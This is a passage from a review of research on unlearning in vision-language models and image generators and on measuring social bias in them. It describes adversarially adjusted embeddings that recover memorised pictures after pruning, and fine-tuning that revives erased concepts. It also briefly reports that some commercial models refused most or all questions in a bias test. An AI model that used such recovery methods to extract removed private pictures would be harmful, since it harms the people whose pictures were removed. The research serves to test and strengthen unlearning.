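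A version of MMUnlearner that changed only the language part of Qwen3-VL-4B reduced the model's accuracy on direct questions about these five from 98.6% to 44.8%. The model's accuracy on the relationship questions rose slightly, from 71.1% to 75.6%. Guessing doesn't explain this result, because the model had scored 24.4% on those questions before learning any of the profiles. For facts it had known in both directions, the model now gave the fact 40% of the time when given the person, but still named the person every time when given the fact.

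Some of the other evidence is less convincing. In the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, the same method left the relationship score at 33.3%, which Sun and colleagues treat as surviving knowledge. But the model scored 28.9% before it learned the profiles, so very little may have survived. They also report that unlearning sometimes made a model better at linking two items to the same person. The correct answer to all of those questions was "yes", and the score often rose for the retained people too, so the model may have become more likely to answer yes.

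The broader definition still better matches what people want when they ask for deletion. Someone who doesn't want strangers to identify them gains little if a model refuses to give their address from their name but still gives their name from the address. The definition can also mislead researchers, because a model can legitimately infer some facts. After unlearning, models could still give the forgotten people's gender in every case by at least one route, and their medication in nearly every case, but the answer to the medication question was "None" for 41 of the 60 people.

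### Evaluations that don't measure forgetting

A benchmark with invented people works only if the model learns about them first. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B had barely learned the profiles in FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench. An unlearning method could then score well for removing names the model had never known. They attribute the poor learning to the small number of examples and to the question format, since nearly all the questions showed a face without giving the name. The model had to learn whose face it was and the facts about that person at the same time.

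Their own benchmark, ReMem, has 100 pictures and 100 questions for each of 20 people, and most of the questions include the person's name. After training on it, the same model gave the right details 91.5% of the time. Unlearning then looked much harder. With NPO, the best of five methods at forgetting, the model still gave 21.8% of the details it was meant to forget when the question included the name, and 32.1% when the pictures and wording were new. It also gave only 50.5% of the details it should have kept.

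Kwon and colleagues also measure how highly the model ranks the right answer among all possible answers, from 0 (last) to 100 (first). NPO scored about 52 on the same questions, which they interpret as a sign of shallow forgetting. But random ranking would average 50, and a retrained model with no other clues should score about the same. A score of 0 would be worse, because the model could only rank the right answer last every time if it still had information about that answer.

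Khan and colleagues checked MLLMU-Bench by training one model on all the profiles and another without the forget set. The first answered 18.9% of the forget-set questions correctly and the second 6.2%. This 12.7-point difference is below the 15 points they required, so they left the benchmark out of their main tests. They chose that cut-off themselves, and the first model had learned something from the forget set. But an unlearning method's effect can only be measured within that 12.7-point range, which is too narrow to rank several methods with 100 questions.

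They found further problems that a researcher could easily miss:

- MMBench, a general test of image understanding, has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions. A random split puts copies of about half the forget-set questions in the retain set.
- A scoring rule that accepted any answer containing the right letter gave an untrained model 87%. It gave the same model 84% when the researchers deliberately marked a wrong letter as right.
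- Two coding mistakes removed almost all the memorisation that the researchers were trying to study, and the software finished without an error message.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues against testing unlearning on invented people. A model learns about them in a short fine-tuning run just before the test, so unlearning may do little more than reverse that run. In the paper's experiments, knowledge from fine-tuning collapsed within one pass through the forget set, while knowledge of real people and landmarks from the original training faded much more slowly.

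They also offer a proof that removing older knowledge has a cost. Suppose that the model's score on the target must fall by γ, and that it can change by at most *K* for each unit of change in the parameters. The parameters must then move by at least γ/*K*. Suppose also that retained performance can improve at a rate of at most *b*, and that any move carries a penalty, set by μ, that grows with the square of the distance. If the required move is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the possible improvement, then:

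loss of retained performance ≥ μγ²/(2*K*²) − *b*γ/*K*

With invented values of μ = 1, *K* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, lowering the target score by 0.5 causes damage of at least 0.075, and lowering it by 1 causes damage of at least 0.4. The proof depends heavily on the penalty, which assumes that every change to the model does some damage, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Removing knowledge added by fine-tuning need not do any damage, because the developer can return to the earlier parameters.

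The GEMMU benchmark uses 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, and tests each method on pictures it didn't train on. None of the nine methods tested solved the task. Gradient difference did best overall on LLaVA-1.5-7B. It cut correct multiple-choice answers about the forgotten pictures from 74.9% to 4.3%, but also cut those about the retained pictures from 72.3% to 48.5%. On Qwen3-VL-8B, RMU cut correct answers about the forgotten pictures from 88.8% to 2.5% and hardly reduced accuracy on the retained ones. However, the model still answered 83.9% of questions correctly when they gave the subject's name instead of a picture, so RMU had stopped it recognising the subject in a picture but had not removed the facts.

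The ranking of unlearning methods also depends on the training settings. RMU clearly beat KL minimisation at a learning rate of 0.00001 but did much worse than it at 0.00005. Many earlier studies used the same setting for every method, so their rankings may mostly reflect which method that setting suited.

Even a well-run test can reward the wrong result if it treats the lowest score on the forget set as the best. In Khan and colleagues' experiments with general picture questions, models retrained without the forget set still answered 77% to 85% of it correctly, because they could work out many answers from other knowledge. The researchers therefore measured each unlearned model's distance from the retrained one:

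distance = |difference in forget-set accuracy| + |difference in retain-set accuracy|

For LLaVA on MMBench, the retrained model scored 81% on the forget set and 96% on the retain set. The original model scored 99% and 95%, so its distance from the retrained model, the sum of the two differences, was 0.19. An unlearned model that scored 10% and 40% would appear to forget very well, but its distance would be 1.27, much worse than the original model's.

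Khan and colleagues made 234 unlearned models, of which 170 still answered at least 70% of the retain-set questions. Of those 170, 78% had moved closer to the retrained model's scores, but 94% had moved further from it in their internal values on the forget-set questions. Both comparisons used only one retrained model for each setting, and the second may partly reflect how much the unlearning changed the model overall. Even so, the methods seem to reach similar scores by some means other than removing what the data had added.

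A further experiment shows why that difference can matter. The researchers trained LLaVA on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with pictures, and varied the order of the answer options so that it would learn the content of the answers and not just their letters. After unlearning, they reordered the options in the forget-set questions that the model now got wrong. The unlearned models answered 25% of these correctly in every new order, compared with 6% for the retrained model.

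## Removing memorised pictures from image generators

When a photographer asks a developer to remove one photograph of a red car from an image generator, the model should stop reproducing that photograph but still draw cars, including red ones. Sarwar and colleagues call this *instance-level* forgetting and distinguish it from *concept-level* forgetting, such as making the model forget cars altogether. Removing the Lotz portrait is instance-level forgetting, while removing Mario is concept-level.

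Methods designed to remove concepts are poorly suited to removing single pictures. Karnik and colleagues point out that a memorised picture is often a quirk of the training data, so it is hard to specify as a concept to remove. No word identifies one particular photograph the way "car" identifies a concept.

### Erasing a concept

Most concept erasure changes how the generator responds to a word. The software compares the model's noise estimate for the prompt "car" with a target, such as the original model's estimate without a prompt:

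forget loss = ‖(estimate for "car") − (target estimate)‖²

As this loss falls, the word "car" has less and less effect on the picture. A second loss keeps the estimates for other prompts close to their original values. Other methods edit the attention layers directly, so that "car" has the same effect as a neutral word.

Either way, the model may still be able to draw a car from an input other than the word. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) tested this by looking for starting noise from which an erased model would produce a picture of the erased concept. If the concept were gone, no likely starting noise should produce a good picture of it. The researchers found likely starting noise that did, for many erasure methods and several kinds of concept.

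*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) sketches a proof that adding random noise during generation can bring back an erased concept if the model's estimates retain a weak trace of it. The proof shows only that the probability of this happening is above zero, and it could be too small to matter in practice.

Further training is a more practical risk, since it can restore erased concepts, as it can unlearned names. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), an erasure method called MACE removed cars from Stable Diffusion v1.4, but after fine-tuning, cars reappeared even for the prompt "A photo of an airplane". In a test with ten erased celebrities, fine-tuning on only 50 samples produced a 16% resurgence.

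### Cutting out the responsible weights

An alternative for single pictures is *pruning*, which means finding the parameters that hold the picture and setting them to zero. It is quick and needs no retraining, and users of an open-weight model can't switch it off as they can a filter. But it assumes that a memorised picture depends on a small number of identifiable parameters.

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched the layers that carry the prompt's content into the picture for *neurons* responsible for memorisation. Neurons are the units of a layer, and each outputs a number. The NeMo method first checks quickly for copying by comparing the model's first noise estimates from ten different starting noises. With a memorised prompt, these estimates look much the same.

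NeMo then compares each neuron's output for the memorised prompt with its usual output for ordinary prompts. It switches off the neurons that are more than five standard deviations from normal. If the first estimates still look too alike, it gradually lowers the cut-off and switches off more. Many of these neurons are irrelevant, so NeMo switches them back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one, and keeps off only those whose return would restore the copying.

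For prompts that produced verbatim copies, the median number of neurons selected was four, and for 28 prompts it was just one. Two neurons, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts. Switching off the selected neurons cut the median SSCD similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. Picture quality hardly changed, even with 750 neurons off.

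Hintersdorf and colleagues describe four neurons as triggers for a copy of a photograph that other parts of the network produce, and didn't conclude that the neurons contain the photograph themselves.

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, instead adapted Wanda, a pruning method for language models. It scores each weight, or single parameter, by its size and by how strong its input usually is:

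importance = |weight| × strength of its input

Each weight's score is its size multiplied by the size of its input, so a weight of 0.2 with an input of 10 scores 2 and matters more than a weight of 0.5 with an input of 1, which scores 0.5. The researchers calculated these scores for a set of memorised prompts in a different group of layers. Among the top-scoring 1% of weights in each row, they set to zero those that scored higher with the memorised prompts than with an empty prompt.

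Chavhan and colleagues used ten different sets of ten prompts to choose which weights to prune. The sets led to largely the same weights, and pruning with one set also reduced copying for prompts outside it. They concluded that memorised pictures share one small region of the model. If so, a developer could find ten memorised pictures and reduce copying of hundreds.

### The pictures come back

Success for both methods is measured by what the model generates from the picture's original caption. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), some of whom had also worked on NeMo, tested whether other inputs could still produce the picture. They used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the 500 prompts already known to cause copying, and focused on the 112 that cause verbatim copies.

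The generator receives a prompt as an embedding of 59,136 numbers. The researchers adjusted these numbers directly, using the memorised picture as a guide, without changing the pruned model. They counted a picture as reproducible if at least one of ten outputs had an SSCD score above 0.7. The table also includes two concept-erasure methods, ESD and Concept Ablation, which the researchers applied to individual pictures.

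| Treatment | Reproducible from the caption | Reproducible from an adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | not reported |
| NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| ESD | 11% | 98% |
| Concept Ablation | 29% | 97% |

After Wanda, an ordinary test with captions would have suggested complete success, but adjusted embeddings could still reproduce nearly three-quarters of the pictures. The results were similar for 32 memorised pictures in Stable Diffusion v2.0. Adjusted embeddings reproduced all of them after NeMo and 53% after Wanda.

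Pruning still has some practical value. Kowalczuk and colleagues also tried an existing method that searches for words instead of adjusting the embedding, and it recovered nothing from the pruned models. Their own test can check a claim that a picture has been removed, but it requires the model's parameters and a copy of the picture, so nobody could use it to obtain a private photograph they had never seen.

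### Does recovery show that the picture is still stored?

A serious objection to this check is that a long enough search might find an embedding that describes any picture to the model in full, whether or not the model had stored it. The search has this much freedom because the embedding has 59,136 numbers, while the compressed picture that Stable Diffusion produces has only 16,384.

Kowalczuk and colleagues found that after 1,000 adjustments they could make the original model reproduce every one of 100 ordinary photographs it had not memorised. Recovering a picture is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the model stored it. The argument for storage depends on how much adjustment the picture needs.

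The main test therefore allowed only 50 adjustments, and the same search was also run on pictures that the model had not memorised. The search recovered none of these in the main results and 2% in a more detailed set. The detailed results also show how the gap between memorised and non-memorised pictures changes with the length of the search.

| Adjustments | Memorised, after NeMo | Memorised, after Wanda | Not memorised |
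|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 79% | 18% | 0% |
| 50 | 99% | 73% | 2% |
| 150 | 99% | 91% | 25% |

The answer to the objection is convincing for NeMo, because one small adjustment can't have supplied a whole photograph, so the model must have held nearly all of it. The evidence for Wanda is weaker, because most pictures took between 10 and 50 adjustments. Wanda may have damaged some of the stored information, and the adjusted embedding may have supplied what was missing. But these pictures still took far fewer adjustments than ordinary ones, which usually needed about 500.

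The control compares different pictures, which is a weakness. Memorised pictures include many posters and product shots, some of which may be easier to reproduce than an ordinary photograph for reasons unrelated to training. Kowalczuk and colleagues partly addressed this by testing pictures that the model had just generated itself, which should be about as easy for it to reproduce as any picture can be. Even these took up to 200 adjustments. The ideal control would be a copy of Stable Diffusion trained without the memorised pictures, but that would be very expensive.

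The researchers also tried to rule out unnatural embeddings by limiting their overall size to the range that real prompts produce. The model could still reproduce ordinary photographs, but the number of adjustments needed rose to 2,000, or to 10,000 under the strictest limit. Memorised pictures still needed no more than 50. These results seem to show a very large difference in effort, but no sharp line between "stored" and "not stored".

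### Is a memorised picture in one place?

If a picture had its own small set of weights, NeMo and Wanda should find roughly the same set whichever input produced the picture. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this by taking one memorised picture and searching from 100 random embeddings for ones that reproduced it. All 100 searches succeeded. The resulting embeddings weren't clustered around the original caption or one another, and were even slightly further apart than the starting points.

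The model also produced the same picture through very different internal activity. The researchers compared the values in the layers that NeMo and Wanda examine. In NeMo's layers, the values varied about as much between 100 embeddings for the same picture as between the captions of 100 different memorised pictures. In Wanda's layers, they varied slightly less.

As a result, each pruning method selected different sets of weights for the same picture. The researchers measured the overlap between two selections as the number of weights in both, divided by the number in at least one. For Wanda, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer. It was above 0.8 in the other layers, but mainly because NeMo selected few or no weights in them and the researchers counted two empty selections as perfect agreement. Selections for captions of different pictures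 overlapped about as much, so the selected weights can't be specific to one picture.

Repeating the pruning didn't help much. After five rounds of using NeMo to remove the neurons behind each newly found embedding, 99% of the pictures were still recoverable. Cutting 10% of the weights with Wanda, rather than 1%, left only 1% of the pictures recoverable but seriously damaged the model. Its FID, a standard measure of picture quality on which lower is better, rose from 14.4 to 37.3, and the model followed prompts related to the removed pictures less well.

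This is strong evidence that NeMo and Wanda don't find where a picture is stored, but weaker evidence that no such place exists. Many different inputs could lead to the same store, and NeMo's developers had already said that the neurons it finds only trigger the copy. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that activity varied similarly in the other layers, but they didn't search those layers for weights to remove. They also found that fine-tuning a small set of added parameters didn't fully remove the pictures, even with ten times as much training as they needed when they changed the whole model.

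### Fine-tuning against the adjusted embeddings

Since many inputs can lead to the same memorised picture, Kowalczuk and colleagues repeatedly searched for embeddings that reproduced it, then fine-tuned all the model's parameters so that those embeddings produced substitutes with similar content but different details. They made the substitutes with NeMo, which is good at producing a different picture from the same caption. They also trained the model on ordinary captioned pictures to preserve its general ability.

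After five passes, the model reproduced none of the 112 pictures from their captions and about 2% from adjusted embeddings. The researchers' formula puts the whole process at a little over two hours on one A100 processor. Both parts of the training were necessary. Training on only the ordinary pictures left 98% of the memorised ones recoverable, and training on only the substitutes more than doubled the model's FID.

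With both, FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6, but other measures show some loss. An automatic measure of human preference ranked pictures from five versions of the model, and the average rank worsened from 2.61 for the original to 3.19 after removal. Further training on 80,000 ordinary pictures improved it to 2.74, and only 3% of the memorised pictures were recoverable afterwards. That low figure is encouraging, because this kind of extra training brought erased concepts back in *Unstable Unlearning*.

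The 2% figure also depends on the length of the search. When the researchers started from random embeddings and made 100 adjustments, they recovered 29% of the pictures. The same number of adjustments recovered 8% of pictures that the model had never memorised, although those searches started from captions. By the researchers' own standard, the default training may therefore have left a trace of some pictures. When they tested a version trained against longer searches in the same way, they recovered 5%, which is no more than for pictures it had never memorised.

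Other methods for removing single pictures have mostly been tested under easier conditions. SISS, which combines gradient ascent on the unwanted picture with ordinary training on others, left 39% of 112 pictures recoverable from adjusted embeddings. That figure is slightly unfair to SISS, because the researchers couldn't produce the mixture of copies and new pictures that it needs for nine of the pictures, so they left those untreated.

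A newer method, *ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025), takes a noisy version of the memorised picture and trains the model to turn it into similar pictures from the retain set. Leghettas and Püschel (2026), in *BEND*, applied this method to Stable Diffusion and found that nearly all the weight fell on the single most similar picture. For 10 of 48 memorised pictures, that neighbour had an SSCD similarity score above 0.5 with the original, so the model was being trained to replace one copy with a near-copy.

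BEND instead trains the model towards the average of several different pictures. Because this average is blurred, the loss function mainly compares broad layout and leaves the model free to add sharp detail. One BEND model removed all 48 pictures at once, with better picture quality than versions of ReTrack. Its score on SSCD, which measures how similar the model's outputs are to the removed pictures, was 0.084, against 0.094 to 0.120 for ReTrack. However, pruned models also scored well on this measure until Kowalczuk and colleagues adjusted the embeddings.

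### What the developer has to know first

Adversarial fine-tuning, the method of Kowalczuk and colleagues, can target only memorised pictures that have already been found, because the developer needs each picture and its caption to search for the embeddings that produce it. Wanda could reduce copying even for prompts that were not used in applying it, but it suppressed the memorised pictures rather than removing them. There is no comparable evidence that removal by adversarial fine-tuning extends to pictures it did not target.

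Stable Diffusion v1.4, released in 2022, is the only model with a comprehensive public list of its memorised pictures. For v2.0, Kowalczuk and colleagues could confirm only 32 memorised pictures, and their method reduced the share that could be recovered to 6%. Nobody has shown that the method works on a current generator. A developer could compile a list from its own training data, but would miss any picture that the model produces only occasionally or from a prompt the developer didn't try.

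Requests to delete pictures arrive over months or years, so a developer would have to remove pictures from the same model repeatedly. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) addresses the risk that a later deletion brings back a picture that an earlier one removed. The developer would therefore have to keep copies of the deleted pictures, or at least descriptors of them, to check that they stay deleted.

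## How social bias is learned and measured

Because social bias is a pattern across many pictures, deleting memorised ones doesn't remove it, and researchers study it by counting who appears in the training data and how captions describe them. They then test what a model does across hundreds of prompts or faces.

### Pictures, captions and filters

The most complete count of people by apparent gender and race covers LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to mark about 200 million people in the dataset's pictures and label each person's apparent gender and race. The software labelled 42% as men and 35% as women. It labelled about 28% as white, roughly four times the share labelled as Black, the next largest group, and couldn't assign a race to more than half. The race labels are rough, since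 two human annotators agreed with each other only moderately and the software's labels matched theirs about as well.

Captions also describe these groups differently. Among pictures whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, men's share was 57% higher than in the whole dataset. The share of people who looked Middle Eastern was about three times as high, the share of Black people was one and a half times as high, and the share of white people was 22% lower. A caption describes a whole picture, so some of these people were presumably victims, lawyers or actors, but the model learns from the pairing of picture and caption whatever their role.

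People who write captions tend to mention what is unusual. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that 68% of Stable Diffusion's training captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The word "mechanic" without a stated gender is therefore linked to men even more strongly than the share of men in the pictures would suggest.

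Dataset builders then decide which pairs to keep, often with a model that scores how well the caption matches the picture. LAION dropped a pair from LAION-400M if CLIP scored its similarity below 0.3. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) criticised this because OpenAI had already reported that CLIP put about 14% of pictures of Black people in categories such as "gorilla", "thief" or "criminal". *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that CLIP filtering of CommonPool excluded data about LGBTQ+ people and non-Western places at higher rates.

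Filters also miss some offensive material. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, 2023) reported that filtering by images alone left some hateful captions in the data. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the audit in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found that hateful content was nearly 12% more frequent in LAION's 2-billion-pair English dataset than in the smaller LAION-400M.

Models can learn some social associations from text alone. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) describes earlier work showing that embeddings trained only on text linked occupations with men or women. A vision-language model that contains a language model trained on large amounts of text can therefore connect women with nursing even if its image encoder does not.

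### How closely models follow the data

To measure bias in a matching model, researchers compare how well a word matches pictures of two groups. For a word *c*, Girrbach and colleagues calculate:

*d*(*c*) = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) / standard deviation of the similarities

Suppose "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.24 to pictures of women and 0.22 to pictures of men, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Then *d* is 1, which means the model associates the word more with women than with men. A word equally similar to both groups would have a *d* of 0.

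For more than 2,000 words, the researchers compared *d* with the share of women in the training pictures. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a linear fit to that share explained 57% to 71% of the variation in *d* between words, depending on the test pictures. They also generated at least 100 pictures per word with two early versions of Stable Diffusion. The training data explained 63% to 64% of the variation in the share of women in the generated pictures.

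This is good evidence that models learn much of their gender bias simply from how often men and women appear with each word. Nobody retrained the models on balanced data, so it isn't known whether balancing those counts would remove 60% to 70% of the bias. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white.

A model can also exaggerate the imbalance in its data, which researchers call *amplification*. Seshadri and colleagues measure it for each occupation as:

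amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

Bias amplification can be measured by how much further the percentage of women is from 50% in the generated pictures than in the training pictures. In one example, women make up 25% of the engineers in the training data but only 10% of those that Stable Diffusion generates. These figures are 25 and 40 percentage points from 50%, so the amplification is 15 percentage points.

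However, the prompt "A photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't mention gender, while many of the training captions do. Among captions that don't, only 10% of the engineers are women. The model reproduced that proportion, so the amplification is 40 − 40 = 0.

Across 62 occupations, the average amplification was 12.6 points when the researchers used any caption that named the occupation. It fell to 8.7 when they left out captions that mentioned gender, and to 4.4 when they also chose the captions most similar to the prompts. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing prompts with captions that were unlike them. The choice of captions does not change the generated pictures, and nine out of ten pictures of an engineer still show a man.

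*How I Met Your Bias* (2025) measures only how the gender balance in generated pictures of lawyers changes with the settings used to generate them. It doesn't estimate a baseline for Stable Diffusion's training data, because the right comparison is hard to choose.

The formula also fails when a model reverses an imbalance. About 92% of hair stylists in the United States are women, but women made up only 31% of the hair stylists in pictures from SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model. With the workforce as the baseline, the formula gives 19 − 42 = −23, as if the bias had fallen, although the share of women is 61 points too low. Seshadri and colleagues leave such cases out. Gupta and Brown avoid the problem by subtracting the workforce percentage from the percentage in the pictures, which gives −61.

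### From one model to another

Developers who reuse a matching model may also reuse its associations. Some generators were *CLIP-guided*, meaning that they adjusted a picture to raise CLIP's score for how well it matched the prompt. If CLIP matches "American" better with pale faces, this process makes faces paler. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) describes research by Wolfe and Caliskan in which CLIP-guided generators lightened the skin of Black people in the starting pictures when the prompt named a national identity.

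Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP-style text encoder. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared neutral prompts with masculine and feminine versions of them at three stages: the text embedding, denoising and the finished picture. The prompt versions already differed in their embeddings, and the differences continued through to the pictures. The researchers found the same trend in Stable Diffusion models with different text encoders and concluded that the bias originates in the text embedding.

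The embedding can't be the only source, though, because Stable Diffusion also learned from pictures in which most engineers were men. Text encoders trained on similar web data probably share associations, so the agreement between versions doesn't show how much of the bias comes from the encoder and how much from the generator's own training.

CLIP's image encoder can carry bias into other systems in the same way. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) cites an audit that found significant bias in a CLIP-based robot when its instructions used words such as "criminal", "homemaker" and "doctor". To measure how much bias an image-reading model inherits from its encoder, researchers would have to train it with different encoders and keep everything else the same.

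### Harmful labels

Another common measure for a matching model is the share of people in each group who receive a label from a list of harmful ones. The result depends heavily on which labels the model can choose from. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* warned about this when OpenAI released CLIP, because any developer can invent a category and the model will return some result. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for pictures using words from a list of 374. For "terrorist", CLIP returned mostly pictures of Middle Eastern men.

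In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested models on Casual Conversations, a collection of videos in which paid or volunteer participants gave their own age and gender. The main results come from the collection's second version, which has 5,567 people from seven countries. The researchers cropped the faces and had each model choose among about 1,000 everyday labels plus "people" and "face". They counted a result as harmful if at least three of the model's top five labels were apes, monkeys, "pig" or "cockroach".

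Across the models, an average of 72.9% of results were harmful for people with the darkest skin and 21.6% for those with the lightest. For BLIP-2, a newer model with extra training in captioning, the figures were 44.5% and 6.7%. The paper describes people with darker skin as 4 to 7 times more likely to receive harmful labels, but the ratios from these figures are 3.4 and 6.6.

BLIP-2 looks worse than average by ratio but better by difference, with a gap of 38 percentage points compared with 51. It also gave harmful labels to fewer people with dark skin. An audit needs the difference to show this improvement and the ratio to show how unequally the remaining errors fall.

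The direction of the gender gap also differed between models. One CLIP model gave harmful results for 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2 gave them for 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men. Larger CLIP encoders didn't consistently produce more harmful labels, but they assigned higher confidence to the ones they produced.

This test exaggerates how often the models confuse people with animals. Only two labels, "people" and "face", clearly describe a person, so a model could rank both at the top and still fail because its next three labels were monkeys. But this applies to every skin tone, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

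Birhane and colleagues asked whether more training data makes such labels more or less common. They tested 14 CLIP-style models, some trained on LAION-400M and others on LAION's 2 billion English image-text pairs. The test pictures showed 597 consenting people in identical grey T-shirts with neutral expressions. Each model chose among eight labels, which were "human being", "animal", the names of three apes, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". Only "human being" was harmless.

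In the largest models, the larger dataset raised the probability of "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In smaller models, it lowered the probability by 20% and 47% respectively. These results don't support a general rule that more data makes bias worse. The finding for large models comes from a single design, and LAION lowered its CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset, so the two datasets differ in more than size.

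Very small differences in similarity can decide the label in this test. The researchers multiplied each cosine score by 100 before converting them to probabilities, as is usual for CLIP. If a face scores 0.25 with "criminal" and 0.22 with "human being", the model favours "criminal" by about 20 to 1 (*e*³). Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels or wording could reverse their results. The test is therefore better evidence that carelessly chosen categories can produce racist labels than it is of how a CLIP-based product behaves.

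### Image generators from 2022 to 2026

Early audits of image generators found stereotypes in response to ordinary prompts. For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) made 100 pictures with Stable Diffusion for each of a series of prompts. An automated classifier labelled 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% in the US workforce. All the flight attendants were women, although women are only a slight majority of real ones. A prompt for an Ethiopian man and his car produced a picture that suggested poverty, while the same prompt with "American" did not. DALL·E also produced stereotypes, despite the safeguards OpenAI had added.

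In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni and colleagues extended this work to 150 occupations and found that men and white people dominated the pictures throughout, as Gupta and Brown recount.

Gupta and Brown tested whether later versions of Stable Diffusion were fairer. They made 2,000 pictures with each of four versions, using 20 occupations and five gender-neutral prompts. The table lists the versions from oldest to newest and compares their results with an equal split and with US labour statistics.

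| Generator | Pictures showing men | Average distance from an equal split | Women's share compared with the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | −27.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | −27.6 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | −31.2 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | −20.4 points |

SDXL was the most skewed towards men, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was the least. The newest version improved most on jobs that women usually do. Men made up 45% of the teachers it depicted, compared with 76% to 83% in the older versions. But they made up 98% of the pilots, compared with 80% to 88% in the older versions. The share of white people in the images also rose slightly, from 56.7% in the oldest version to 62.0% in the newest.

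Besides exaggerating existing stereotypes, these models also showed men in 57.6% of their pictures of the ten occupations that Gupta and Brown classed as historically female. The generators seem to combine job stereotypes with a general tendency to draw men, which would explain why they often drew hair stylists and social workers as men.

The gender labels came from DeepFace, a face-analysis program. One researcher checked only 50 of them and agreed with 48. The researchers also made all the pictures at 512 by 512 pixels, smaller than SDXL was designed for, which could have affected its results. Errors on this scale could change the ranking of versions with similar results, but they can't plausibly explain why 97% to 100% of the pictures of programmers showed men.

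In a small comparison on five strongly stereotyped jobs, Gupta and Brown found that about 68% of the pictures from GPT Image 1, a newer commercial generator, showed men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. This is weak evidence of improvement, because they made only 100 pictures with GPT Image 1 and used one prompt per job.

Balestrio tested two generators available in January 2026, Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, on prompts that mentioned no job. Each generator made 400 photorealistic pictures for each of four phrases: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". DeepFace labelled 94% of Nano Banana's people as women and 71% of GPT Image 1.5's as men. It labelled about 96% of Nano Banana's people and 97% of GPT Image 1.5's as white. It labelled no one in Nano Banana's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian.

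GPT Image 1.5 produced men 99% of the time when the prompt said "a human being", but women 72.5% of the time when it said "someone". Gupta and Brown also found that newer versions of Stable Diffusion were more sensitive to the wording of prompts than older ones. An audit that uses one phrase can therefore get the direction of the bias wrong. Averaging across generators can be just as misleading, since the two generators together produced 61.5% women, a figure that is not representative of either.

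The bias towards drawing men is thus no longer universal, but the bias towards drawing white people has persisted and may be very strong in some commercial products. It is hard to say whether this racial bias has grown, because Balestrio's prompts and models differed from those in the earlier audits.

### Image-reading models and the user's photograph

Most older tests for image-reading models ask about the person in a picture, for example whether a woman is a chief executive or a secretary. Many current models refuse such questions. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) found in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* that GPT-5 refused 83% of the questions they sampled from one test and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all of them. A test that counts biased answers would have few or no answers to assess, and someone could mistake the lack of biased answers for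 fairness.

Hirota and colleagues tested whether the results from 20 models depended on the user's apparent gender or race. They attached a face as the user's own photograph and gave each model an unrelated task. The models had to write a story about an imaginary person, explain a term such as "linear algebra", or answer exam questions. None of them refused.

They measured this with the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual shares and equal ones. If 65% of the stories about engineers were for men and 35% for women, the distance would be ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. The researchers multiplied their scores by 100, so this would be a score of 15.

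The clearest differences were in the stories, where models more often wrote about a mechanic for male users and a nurse for female users. The four commercial models averaged 19.0 across gender and race, and the 16 open-weight models averaged 29.3. GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender, compared with 26.3 for the older GPT-4o. But Claude's score rose from 14.3 for 3.5 Sonnet to 21.6 for 3.7 Sonnet, and one of the newest open-weight models, InternVL3.5-14B, had the highest gender score, 48.0.

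Among the open-weight models, racial bias in the stories tended to rise with model size, while gender bias showed little relation to it. Hirota and colleagues suggest that companies reduce bias by monitoring and updating their models, but didn't test this explanation.

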